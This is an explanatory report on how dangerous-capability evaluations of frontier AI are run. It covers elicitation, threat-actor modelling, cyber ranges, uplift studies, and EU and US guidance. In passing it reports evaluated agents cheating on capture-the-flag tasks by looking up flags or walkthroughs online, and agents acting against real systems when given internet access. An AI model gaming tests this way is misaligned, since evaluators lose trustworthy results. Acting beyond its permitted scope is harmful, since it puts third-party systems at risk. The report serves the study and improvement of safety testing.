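# User Expertise and Tools in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

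## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and the conditions an evaluator must choose

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, usually around the time of a release, as do independent testers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes the tests as central to the safety policies that AI companies have published.

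Many developers name in advance the capabilities that would create an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, and then test each new model for them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers can use the results to decide whether to put a model on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and supplied it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

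Evaluation results also shape safeguards, the measures a developer uses to make a model refuse harmful requests or to block its answers. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the capability level it calls "Critical". A model at that level can, for instance, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a single high-level goal. The company then trained the model to refuse more firmly. *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on cyber requests designed to get past refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

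Governments use the results to warn the public. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, two British ministers cited the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos and urged company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). In December 2026, two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulated network, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

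### Three questions about one model

A claim that a model "can" carry out a cyberattack may be about what the model does at its best, what a particular kind of person can do with it, or what it does in everyday use. These can differ a good deal.

Best-achievable performance is the highest performance that skilled people with good tools and ample resources can get from a model. Nobody observes it directly, so evaluators try to approach it through elicitation, which means using instructions, tools, settings or further training to bring out the ability they want to measure from an already trained model.

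What a person can do with the model also depends on what that person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's existing money, expertise, materials and access to the lower rungs of a ladder, and says AI may add some of the missing rungs. A model that explains a laboratory method adds little for someone with no laboratory, but perhaps a great deal for someone who has one and lacks the method. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same kind of person can do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

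An evaluation of typical use measures how a model performs on average for its ordinary users, with ordinary prompts and the settings of the public product. This helps in judging how reliable a product is, but it is a poor guide to misuse, since the person of concern may be far from typical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore suggests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

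The results people get with a model can understate what the model can do. In the experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They also beat the expert baseline on three of the four sets that had one. Yet the models working alone frequently did better than the novices who were using them, so a test of the models alone would have overstated what these novices achieved.

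### The conditions

Someone has to operate the model, or at least start it. The operator may be a novice (someone without training in the field being tested, though studies define this differently), a professional in that field, or an engineer who writes the initial instructions and then leaves the model to work. A test of misuse should be designed with a threat actor in mind, meaning the kind of attacker the test represents, described by skill, money, time and tools.

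The evaluator must also choose which tools to give the model. On its own, a language model returns text. A scaffold is the software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its records and feeds results back to it. With a scaffold, the model becomes an agent that works in a loop, reacting to what its tools return, with little or no human input. The tools may include a command line, a program for running code, or the internet. Giving an agent realistic tools can put real systems at risk. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents internet access in a cyber test because an attacker would have it. The institute tightened that access after agents in a few runs acted against real systems.

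The evaluator must also decide how much text a model may process in each attempt and how many attempts it gets. A token budget limits how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model may read and write during one attempt. Models tend to succeed more often with a larger budget, at least on long cyber tasks. Crediting the model if any of ten attempts succeeds measures something different from averaging over the ten, and the International Network asks evaluators to document which they used.

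Evaluators must also choose whether to test a model with safeguards, without them, or both ways. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for both. The results aren't interchangeable, because a test without safeguards estimates the harm that someone with unrestricted access could do, while a test with safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* explains, checks whether the model reliably refuses and whether its refusals survive deliberate attack.

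For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the test without safeguards matters most, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer usually cannot recall the model. This test is also somewhat relevant to closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, the capabilities of a leading closed model without safeguards today are a rough forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do in half a year.

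Published scores often combine conditions that suit different measurements. Unless otherwise noted, the scores for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* come from runs with safeguards on and the model at its highest effort setting. A reader who wants to know the model's best performance has to adjust for the safeguards, and a reader who wants to know how the public product performs has to adjust for the effort setting.

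The example below shows how much these choices can affect an evaluation's outcome. Its people, numbers and results are all invented. Suppose an evaluator gives one model one task, which is to find a flaw in a practice server and retrieve a hidden string.

| Run | Operator | Tools | Limits | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person with no security training | Chat window | One hour, one attempt | On | Fails: the model refuses |
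| B | Same person | Chat window | One hour, one attempt | Off | Fails: the person cannot apply the advice |
| C | Security engineer | Scaffold with command line | 1 million tokens, one attempt | Off | Fails: the budget runs out |
| D | Same engineer | Same scaffold | 50 million tokens, ten attempts | Off | Succeeds in two of ten attempts |

The model's parameters are the same in every run. Run A is closest to everyday use, and run D is closest to the best achievable performance. A report that gave only "fail" or "pass" would mislead readers in either case.

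### Test formats and what they leave open

In the cheapest format, the question set, the model answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and a program or a second model marks the answers against a key or an expert's marking scheme. No user takes part, so a high score does not show whether a person could act on the answers. The evaluator still has to choose the model's tools, number of tries and safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned that such automated tests do not mirror real use, and that evaluators should not make strong claims based on them alone.

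Agent tasks require the model to act. In cybersecurity, the common form is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle that the agent solves by obtaining a hidden string, the "flag", from a deliberately vulnerable system. Scoring is simple because it depends only on whether the agent obtains the flag. Human skill affects the result only through the instructions and scaffold written beforehand. The evaluator must choose the scaffold, budget and number of attempts, and these choices may account for much of the difference between two published scores.

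A CTF usually tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one named The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Besides the choices that any agent task requires, the designer of a range must decide how well the network is defended, whether the agent starts with access to it, and whether setting off an alarm has any consequences for the agent.

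In a human uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model, have a comparable group do the same tasks with existing tools such as internet search, and compare the results. This is the most direct way to measure how much a given kind of person gains from a model. Researchers must decide whom to recruit, how much time and coaching to allow, what the comparison group may use, and whether the model's safeguards stay on. The studies are slow, and the AI Security Institute considers it impractical to run them for every capability of concern. The institute also uses expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model freely for days or weeks. Red teaming examines a model in more depth than a question set but less broadly, and the institute usually tries each scenario only once.

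### Missed dangers and overstated ones

An evaluation can miss a danger through under-elicitation, which means testing a model so poorly that its score falls below what a relevant user could get from it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When a different team put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

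The opposite error is to test under conditions that no attacker would have and report the result as a present danger. The December 2026 result on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, could be misread this way. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra got through the range in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, which an attacker could afford. But the model ran with its cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are on. The test is strong evidence of what the model can do at its best, particularly since the designers had planted no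 route into the network, but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company.

Scores can also be too high because evaluators tuned their prompts on the same questions they later report results for, or because the agent cheated. NIST, the US standards agency, found from transcripts that an agent had solved some capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges by looking up the flags or published walkthroughs online.

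Underestimating a model's capabilities may lead to the release of a dangerous model, which is hard to undo if its weights are open. An overestimate may keep a useful model from people who would have used it to defend their systems, or make official warnings less credible.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task under the conditions tested. Better tools or more time might let it do more, so the result is a lower bound on its best achievable performance. For example, the AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network. Such a conclusion assumes that success on a test network would carry over to a real one.

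A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt was poor, the scaffold clumsy or the budget too small. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's capabilities, and conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability.

An evaluator can also miss a capability by chance. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. If that was its true success rate, a single run would fail 70% of the time, and three runs would all fail about a third of the time. Even ten failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 26%. More failed runs would lower that limit, but only for the setup tested.

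The same model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the institute did not conclude that Mythos was bad at attacking such equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this does not prove that the April version could have done the same, but it does show that a developer's next version may soon succeed where an earlier one failed.

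Failing a test can still be evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues describe "rule out" thresholds, which are scores low enough, on an easy enough test, that the ability is very probably absent. In their example, a model that does worse than science undergraduates on multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting is unlikely to give expert help with real laboratory work. The inference depends on the test being easier than the harmful task, and on the evaluator having seriously tried to get good answers from the model.

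For misuse by people, evaluators need to find only the dangerous abilities that attackers could find, not everything a model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failed search for an ability is then some evidence that attackers could not find it either, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs who lack money and expertise, but might not match a state.

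## Which user a test should stand for

Before choosing tools or budgets, an evaluator has to decide whose abilities the test should reproduce. A red team that can outdo amateurs is good enough if the evaluator is worried about amateurs, but not if the worry is a foreign intelligence service. The evaluator could test for the best that anyone could achieve with the model, match the skill and resources of a particular threat actor, or use the model as an ordinary customer would. Governments and companies have written all three approaches into their standards, sometimes more than one in the same document.

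### The case for each standard

An evaluator who tests for the best achievable performance doesn't need to know who the attackers are. If skilled engineers with good tools and ample computing can't get a model without safeguards to do something dangerous, less able people probably can't either, so one test covers all of them. The result also stays useful for longer. A scaffold that only specialists can build today may be free to download next year, so a score from a specialist's setup is partly a forecast of what everyone else will get.

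A high score does not show who could use the ability. In the biology experiment described earlier, for instance, the models' own scores often overstated what novices achieved with them. A developer that treats every alarming score as a present danger will also restrict many users who pose little risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm.

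Decision-makers usually want to know whether a model would let certain people do something they can't do now. A test comes closer to answering this when its user matches a threat actor. A criminal group with money but few programmers would benefit from different model abilities than a lone biologist with a laboratory would. The UK's AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments partly to model threat actors.

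Evaluators seldom know the attackers well enough to copy them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists this among the main difficulties of assessing misuse. It notes that an organisation may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that a realistic imitation may itself be dangerous or unethical. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the relevant facts about states are classified. An actor's skill is also not fixed, because a novice can download a scaffold that an expert wrote. A fair test of novices should therefore give them the best tools a novice could get, which may be much better than a chat window alone.

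Testing as an ordinary user makes most sense for misuse that takes no skill. The American guidelines cover the generation of non-consensual intimate images as well as weapons and cyberattacks. People who make such images may have no special training, so the risk depends largely on how the public product responds to plain requests. Ordinary-use tests are also easy to repeat and help predict a product's effects across millions of users.

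For serious cyber and biological harm, though, the ordinary user is the wrong person for a test to represent. Most users don't want to hurt anyone, so they never try for long. If one user in a million is dangerous, the average result of the other 999,999 reveals almost nothing about that one.

An evaluator can use more than one standard in the same evaluation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with inexpensive tests that might show that a dangerous capability is absent, then moving to costlier, more precise ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. Best-achievable performance suits the early stage because a failure there reduces the need to recruit novices or experts. If the model succeeds, the evaluator needs to find out who else could get the same result, and a test matched to a threat actor is then worth the cost.

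### Elicitation that bounds a human adversary

An evaluator can also stand in for a threat actor without imitating one. The paper *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, explains how. It defines a capability evaluation more strictly than most evaluators do, as one that produces an upper limit on the score a model will get on some measure of harm in a particular deployment.

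The evaluator first chooses the measure of harm, then builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful activity or contains easier parts of it. In the next step, elicitation, the evaluator tries to find the highest performance the model might reach on that task. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy task to the measure of harm. When the concern is what people might do with the model, Redwood calls the elicitation step "human-bounding". Its purpose is to put an upper bound on the dangerous performance a human adversary could get by prompting, fine-tuning or building software around the model.

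The evaluator replaces the untrusted person with a "bounding adversary", usually a red team, that is at least as dangerous. The red team can have better training and more access than any real attacker. If it fails, any weaker attacker should fail too.

Redwood's human-bounding limit applies only to what a given group of people can do with a model during a given period, so it doesn't contradict Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that evaluations can't set an upper bound on a model's capability.

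The bound holds only if the deployment is "stationary", meaning that the model and its environment stay fixed, and if the red team is more capable than the adversaries it stands for. Redwood compares the two groups on labour and skills. Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer in number and individually less skilled.

During a real deployment, people invent better scaffolds and training methods. The 100 contractors could not match the whole community working with open models, but they can read the same published research as a terrorist, so Redwood expects them to stay ahead of lone actors if they keep up with it. Because an earlier result doesn't limit what attackers can do with newer tools, the developer has to repeat the evaluation as methods improve, treating the deployment as a series of short periods in which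 little changes.

Repeating the test helps only if the developer can still act on the result. While the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access if a new test reveals a danger. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer remove a danger that a later test reveals. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to forecast, before release, how much other people will improve the model. Redwood doubts that a developer could assemble a red team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

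Redwood's argument is convincing for a small number of unskilled attackers and a closed model, but it is weaker when there are many attackers, because comparing skill leaves out luck. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt with the model has a 1% chance of success, whether an attacker or a red team makes it. A red team that makes 20 attempts has about an 82% chance of seeing no success. If 300 attackers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. A red team that stands for many people therefore has to be far better than each of them or make many more attempts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accordingly advises developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist when they assess a risk.

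The bound can also be wrong if the proxy task is harder than the real crime, because a red team may fail at the proxy while a weaker attacker succeeds at the crime. The American guidelines therefore recommend that proxy tasks be at least as easy as the harmful outcome, after allowing for any difficulty that safeguards add.

### What evaluators have and attackers don't

A developer's own evaluators have better access to a closed model than its users do. They may have versions without safety training, and they can fine-tune the model on the ability they are testing for. Barnett and Thiergart think these advantages could make it easier to justify claiming that evaluators have found whatever attackers would find. When a red team has less time or expertise than a relevant attacker, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that the developer compensate by giving the team more access to the model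 or by dividing a complex task into smaller parts.

This lead depends on the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart note that if someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers have essentially the same access as evaluators. They cite expert opinion, from 2024 or earlier, that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models. An evaluation that relies on privileged access should therefore come with evidence that attackers lack that access.

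Attackers have more time than evaluators. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, discussed below, gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Attackers can begin on the day of release and continue for as long as the model is available. A team of ten evaluators working for 20 days puts in 200 person-days. A thousand hobbyists who each spend one day a month on the model would pass that total in the first week. Most of them mean no harm, but they publish their scaffolds and prompts, and an attacker can use them.

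The comparison is least favourable when the attacker is a state, which has money, specialists and secret knowledge. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought states were a less pressing concern for models that did not far exceed human abilities, because a state might find it easier to use its own staff. They made an exception for models that could automate harmful work on a large scale. That exception now matters a great deal in cybersecurity. CSIS wrote in 2026 that AI can discover and exploit software flaws at a speed and scale beyond teams of human experts. A state therefore has good reason to invest in getting the most out of a model, and evaluators can't assume that it won't.

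If a good company red team tries and fails to misuse a model, that is reasonable evidence that amateurs would fail too, provided that the model is closed, its weights are secure and the result is recent. It is much weaker evidence about states, which government evaluators are better placed to assess. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers and outside testers measure what the model can do, while government bodies, which hold sensitive information about threat actors, supply suitable threat profiles to test against.

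### The threshold decides which user matters

Developers usually test a model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. That threshold often states or implies who the user is. The Frontier Model Forum's example, quoted earlier, concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber includes attacks that a model carries out when given a single high-level goal. The user's skill hardly matters there, so no single test could show whether a model has crossed both thresholds.

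CSIS proposes a way to turn a threshold into a test. Its ladder of an actor's resources, described earlier, leads up to a gate, the point at which a harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The evaluator must name the harm and the actor, list what the actor already has, and identify the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens. CSIS also wants evaluators to record which human interventions and physical constraints remain, and how much the model changes the activity's speed, scale, reliability or concealment.

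A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but an ordinary person has no centrifuges or fissile material, so the explanation hardly brings them closer to a nuclear weapon. A state with trained scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what that person lacks, so help with technical analysis or procurement might remove a real bottleneck. An evaluator who tested only members of the public would miss this effect.

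CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used specialised AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can help a well-equipped laboratory with a difficult design problem. It is very little evidence that a novice could do the same, because the work required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening.

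Thresholds about novices, expert teams and autonomous attacks need tests along these lines:

| Threshold | People in the test | What they have without the model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps a novice | People without training in the field | Internet search, public guides, ready-made tools | Whether they get through the whole chain of tasks |
| The model helps an expert team | Specialists who work together | Their own software, literature and equipment | Time saved, or better work, at the step that holds them up |
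| The model carries out an attack from a single goal | Nobody after the first instruction | Existing automated tools | Whether the model finishes, using the best scaffold available |

A novice can fail at any step, so a test that covers only the step where the model helps most will exaggerate the danger. Experts may already be able to complete every step, in which case a pass-or-fail result can hide a large gain, such as finishing in a week instead of three months.

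Novices and experts also need separate tests because a gain for one group doesn't imply a gain for the other. A model that explains textbook methods clearly might help novices greatly but teach experts nothing. A model that produces good candidates for a specialised design might save experts months, while a novice couldn't tell the good candidates from the bad ones. A developer that finds no uplift among novices has therefore not shown that the model is safe when experts use it.

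CSIS recommends that US agencies develop evaluation protocols for particular actors, comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Researchers can recruit novices and, with more effort, experts, but they can't enrol a hostile state in a controlled trial. So a well-resourced red team has to stand in for the most capable actors, with the limits already described.

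### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text, which does not appear to have changed since the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

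Appendix 3.2 of the chapter combines several standards. Companies that sign must evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", such as fine-tuning the model or adjusting its prompts, tools, scaffold, rate limits and the computing it uses while it answers. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also "match the expected use context", for instance by testing the model with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in products that will include it.

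The user in this standard is thus whichever attacker the company puts in its scenario. Choosing a weak attacker doesn't excuse a weak test, because the state-of-the-art requirement still applies, but choosing a strong one can make the standard stricter. If the scenario includes a hostile state, the Code, read literally, requires the company to match that state's ability to draw out dangerous capabilities, which Barnett and Thiergart suspect evaluators might be unable to do.

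The expected use context concerns the software around the model, though it is easy to confuse with ordinary use. A company could satisfy it without including any typical customers in its tests. If a company plans to sell the model as a coding agent with a command line, a test in a bare chat window would not comply.

The resources set out in Appendix 3.4 are those of a professional red team, even where the scenario concerns a novice. The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the suggested qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The team should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the score. The 20 business days mentioned above come from the same appendix.

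The Code covers help for novices as well as for experts. It defines the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could achieve. It uses almost the same terms for cyberattacks. But Appendix 3.2 does not require a company to observe real novices or experts using the model. A company could meet the appendix's elicitation requirements with a strong automated test and still have to argue separately about who would benefit.

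A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. A paper by the research organisation GovAI, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges the other compliance methods non-signatories choose. The paper also finds that the rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. As a result, companies use different methods and baselines, and their results are hard to compare.

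### The American guidelines

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is voluntary and still a draft. The latest version appears to be the second public draft of January 2025, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) listed as open for comment until that March.

The draft sets different standards for testing a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Under Practice 4.1, on capabilities, developers should "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" with prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, developers should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". Under Practice 4.2, on safeguards, developers should compare the red team's "expertise, resources, and time available to those of a relevant threat actor". The team should have at least as much information about the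 model as an attacker would. Developers should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited online interface to the model's parameters.

The EU Code requires a company's tests to match the attacker, while the American draft lets them fall short if the company accounts for the difference. When the attacker is a state, the American wording is easier to follow honestly. But it also gives a company more room to acknowledge a gap and then downplay it, because the draft gives no method for estimating how much the gap matters.

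Developers choose the relevant actor by writing a threat profile, which identifies who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could affect each task, and what harm could follow. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws differently. For chemical and biological misuse, the draft separates states from non-state actors and outlines three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money.

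### Company frameworks

The leading developers have also published frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match those of threat actors.

OpenAI scored highest on it, at 90%, for describing several elicitation strategies in some depth. Anthropic and Microsoft each received 75%. Both acknowledged that tests need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but neither gave quantities such as a budget or a number of attempts. Five of the twelve companies scored zero because they showed no awareness of the issue in their frameworks.

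Google DeepMind's framework refers to attackers in general terms. In one passage the reviewers quote, the company warns that unrestricted access to a model could "significantly increase a threat actor's ability" to develop even more powerful models, but does not specify the actor's skill or budget. The reviewers still rated the company highest of the twelve for explaining how its safety thresholds relate to its threat models.

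Some companies also account for improvements that attackers can make after release. Under its framework, Anthropic considers widely accessible enhancements when it judges a model's capabilities. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools, which is close to the repeated testing that Redwood recommends. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this point.

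These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues explain that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. OpenAI's 90% therefore doesn't mean that its tests come within 10% of what attackers could do. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the scores describe the versions that the reviewers read in 2025. The reviewers found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

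The frameworks are company policies, and many of their commitments contain phrases such as "as appropriate". They still have some legal force. The EU Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to match "realistic" attackers would be particularly hard to enforce if the framework never describes them.

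The practices companies reported in 2025 were just as uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the EU Code's requirements with the evaluations eight developers published. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using scaffolds and flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in weapons tests, versions of the model trained not to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported tool use and up to 12 attempts per task in cyber tests, but did not specify which evaluations used its scaffolds, prompting methods or versions trained not to refuse. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

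To judge whether an evaluation matched the attacker it was meant to represent, a reader needs descriptions of both the attacker and the evaluators, as well as a list of techniques. Fifty attempts, for example, may be more than an amateur would make and far fewer than a state could make. For tests of safeguards, the American draft would have developers record the red team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, time and level of access.

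## How skilled evaluators prepare a model for a test

After choosing which attacker to represent, an evaluator has to get the model to perform as it would for that attacker. A first attempt often falls short because the model misreads its instructions, sends commands in a format the tools reject, or refuses to take part. Evaluators find these faults by trial and error, but they may credit a change that made no difference or stop as soon as the score looks respectable.

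The AI Security Institute runs elicitation as a series of experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) calls the work "part science, part craft" and outlines a checklist that the institute's research teams share. It also cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

### From the first run to the final score

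Evaluators first measure the model's score with a plain setup. They need this baseline to tell how much their later changes helped. The AI Security Institute also has its researchers choose a type of analysis and conduct a pilot study. In this small first run, evaluators can check that the tools respond, the scoring program recognises a correct answer and the logs are complete.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. A hosting company may run a compressed version of a model to save computing power, or limit how much text the model can read at once, so the same model can have different abilities on different hosts. If the early score is far below the developer's, the evaluator should check for problems like these before concluding that the model is weak.

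Next, the evaluator reads transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. The AI Security Institute warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether better engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or whether a bug hindered it. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cyber test in which they ran an agent ten times on each of 40 professional-level CTF challenges. The agent had a command line, a Python interpreter and up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt.

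The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that the agent had sometimes declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the transcripts for common refusal phrases, but the models worded some refusals differently, so the researchers couldn't tell from the search how much of the low score was due to refusals. Anyone who saw only the pass rate could have mistaken refusals for a lack of ability.

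Few teams can read all 400 transcripts from a test like this. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling both passes and failures, and looking closely at tasks where repeated attempts gave different results. They also suggest checking runs that hit a limit and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A suspiciously short successful run may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut. This problem is common. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

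Evaluators should fix major failures before they refine the prompt. If a tool crashes in half of the runs, a comparison of two prompts mostly measures which one happened to have fewer crashes. Once the setup works, evaluators can ask the model to plan or to divide the task into parts, have it reason more, or generate several answers and select the best. The AI Security Institute also uses setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

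The International Network recommends that evaluators record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Evaluators need to run each task several times because a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Researchers at the AI Security Institute report failed ideas as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures.

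The evaluators then fix the model version, host, instructions, tools, settings and scoring rules, and run the final test on tasks they haven't used for tuning.

### Why the final tasks must be new

Suppose a model solves half of all tasks of a certain kind with any of ten differently worded prompts. An evaluator tries every prompt on the same 20 tasks. The model solves 10 tasks per prompt on average, but it does better with some prompts by luck. If the results are independent, the model will solve an average of 13.4 tasks with the best-scoring prompt. An evaluator who reports only the best result will therefore report a success rate of about 67% for a model whose true rate is 50%. On 20 new tasks, the model would again solve about 10 with that prompt.

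In practice, some prompts are better than others, so the top-scoring prompt's result reflects both a real gain and luck. Testing that prompt on new tasks separates the two and also exposes hints that fit only the old tasks. For instance, an evaluator who has watched an agent overlook a certain file might add an instruction to check such files, which would help little on tasks where the answer is somewhere else.

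The International Network calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its July 2026 guidance recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks, on which evaluators experiment by hand and see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts and settings;
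- an evaluation set, typically the other 20 to 30%, which they leave alone until tuning is complete.

With 100 tasks, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune on 72 and keep 24 for the final score. A score from 24 tasks is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points if the model solves half of them. A set of 40 challenges, like the one Dubois and colleagues used, would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test, and the margin would be around 30 points. Repeating each task gives a steadier score on those tasks but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

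The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. Evaluators with thousands of questions can tune on a small share and keep the rest for the final test. Those who have only one cyber range can't usefully divide it, so they would have to tune on other cyber tasks and leave the range untouched until the final test.

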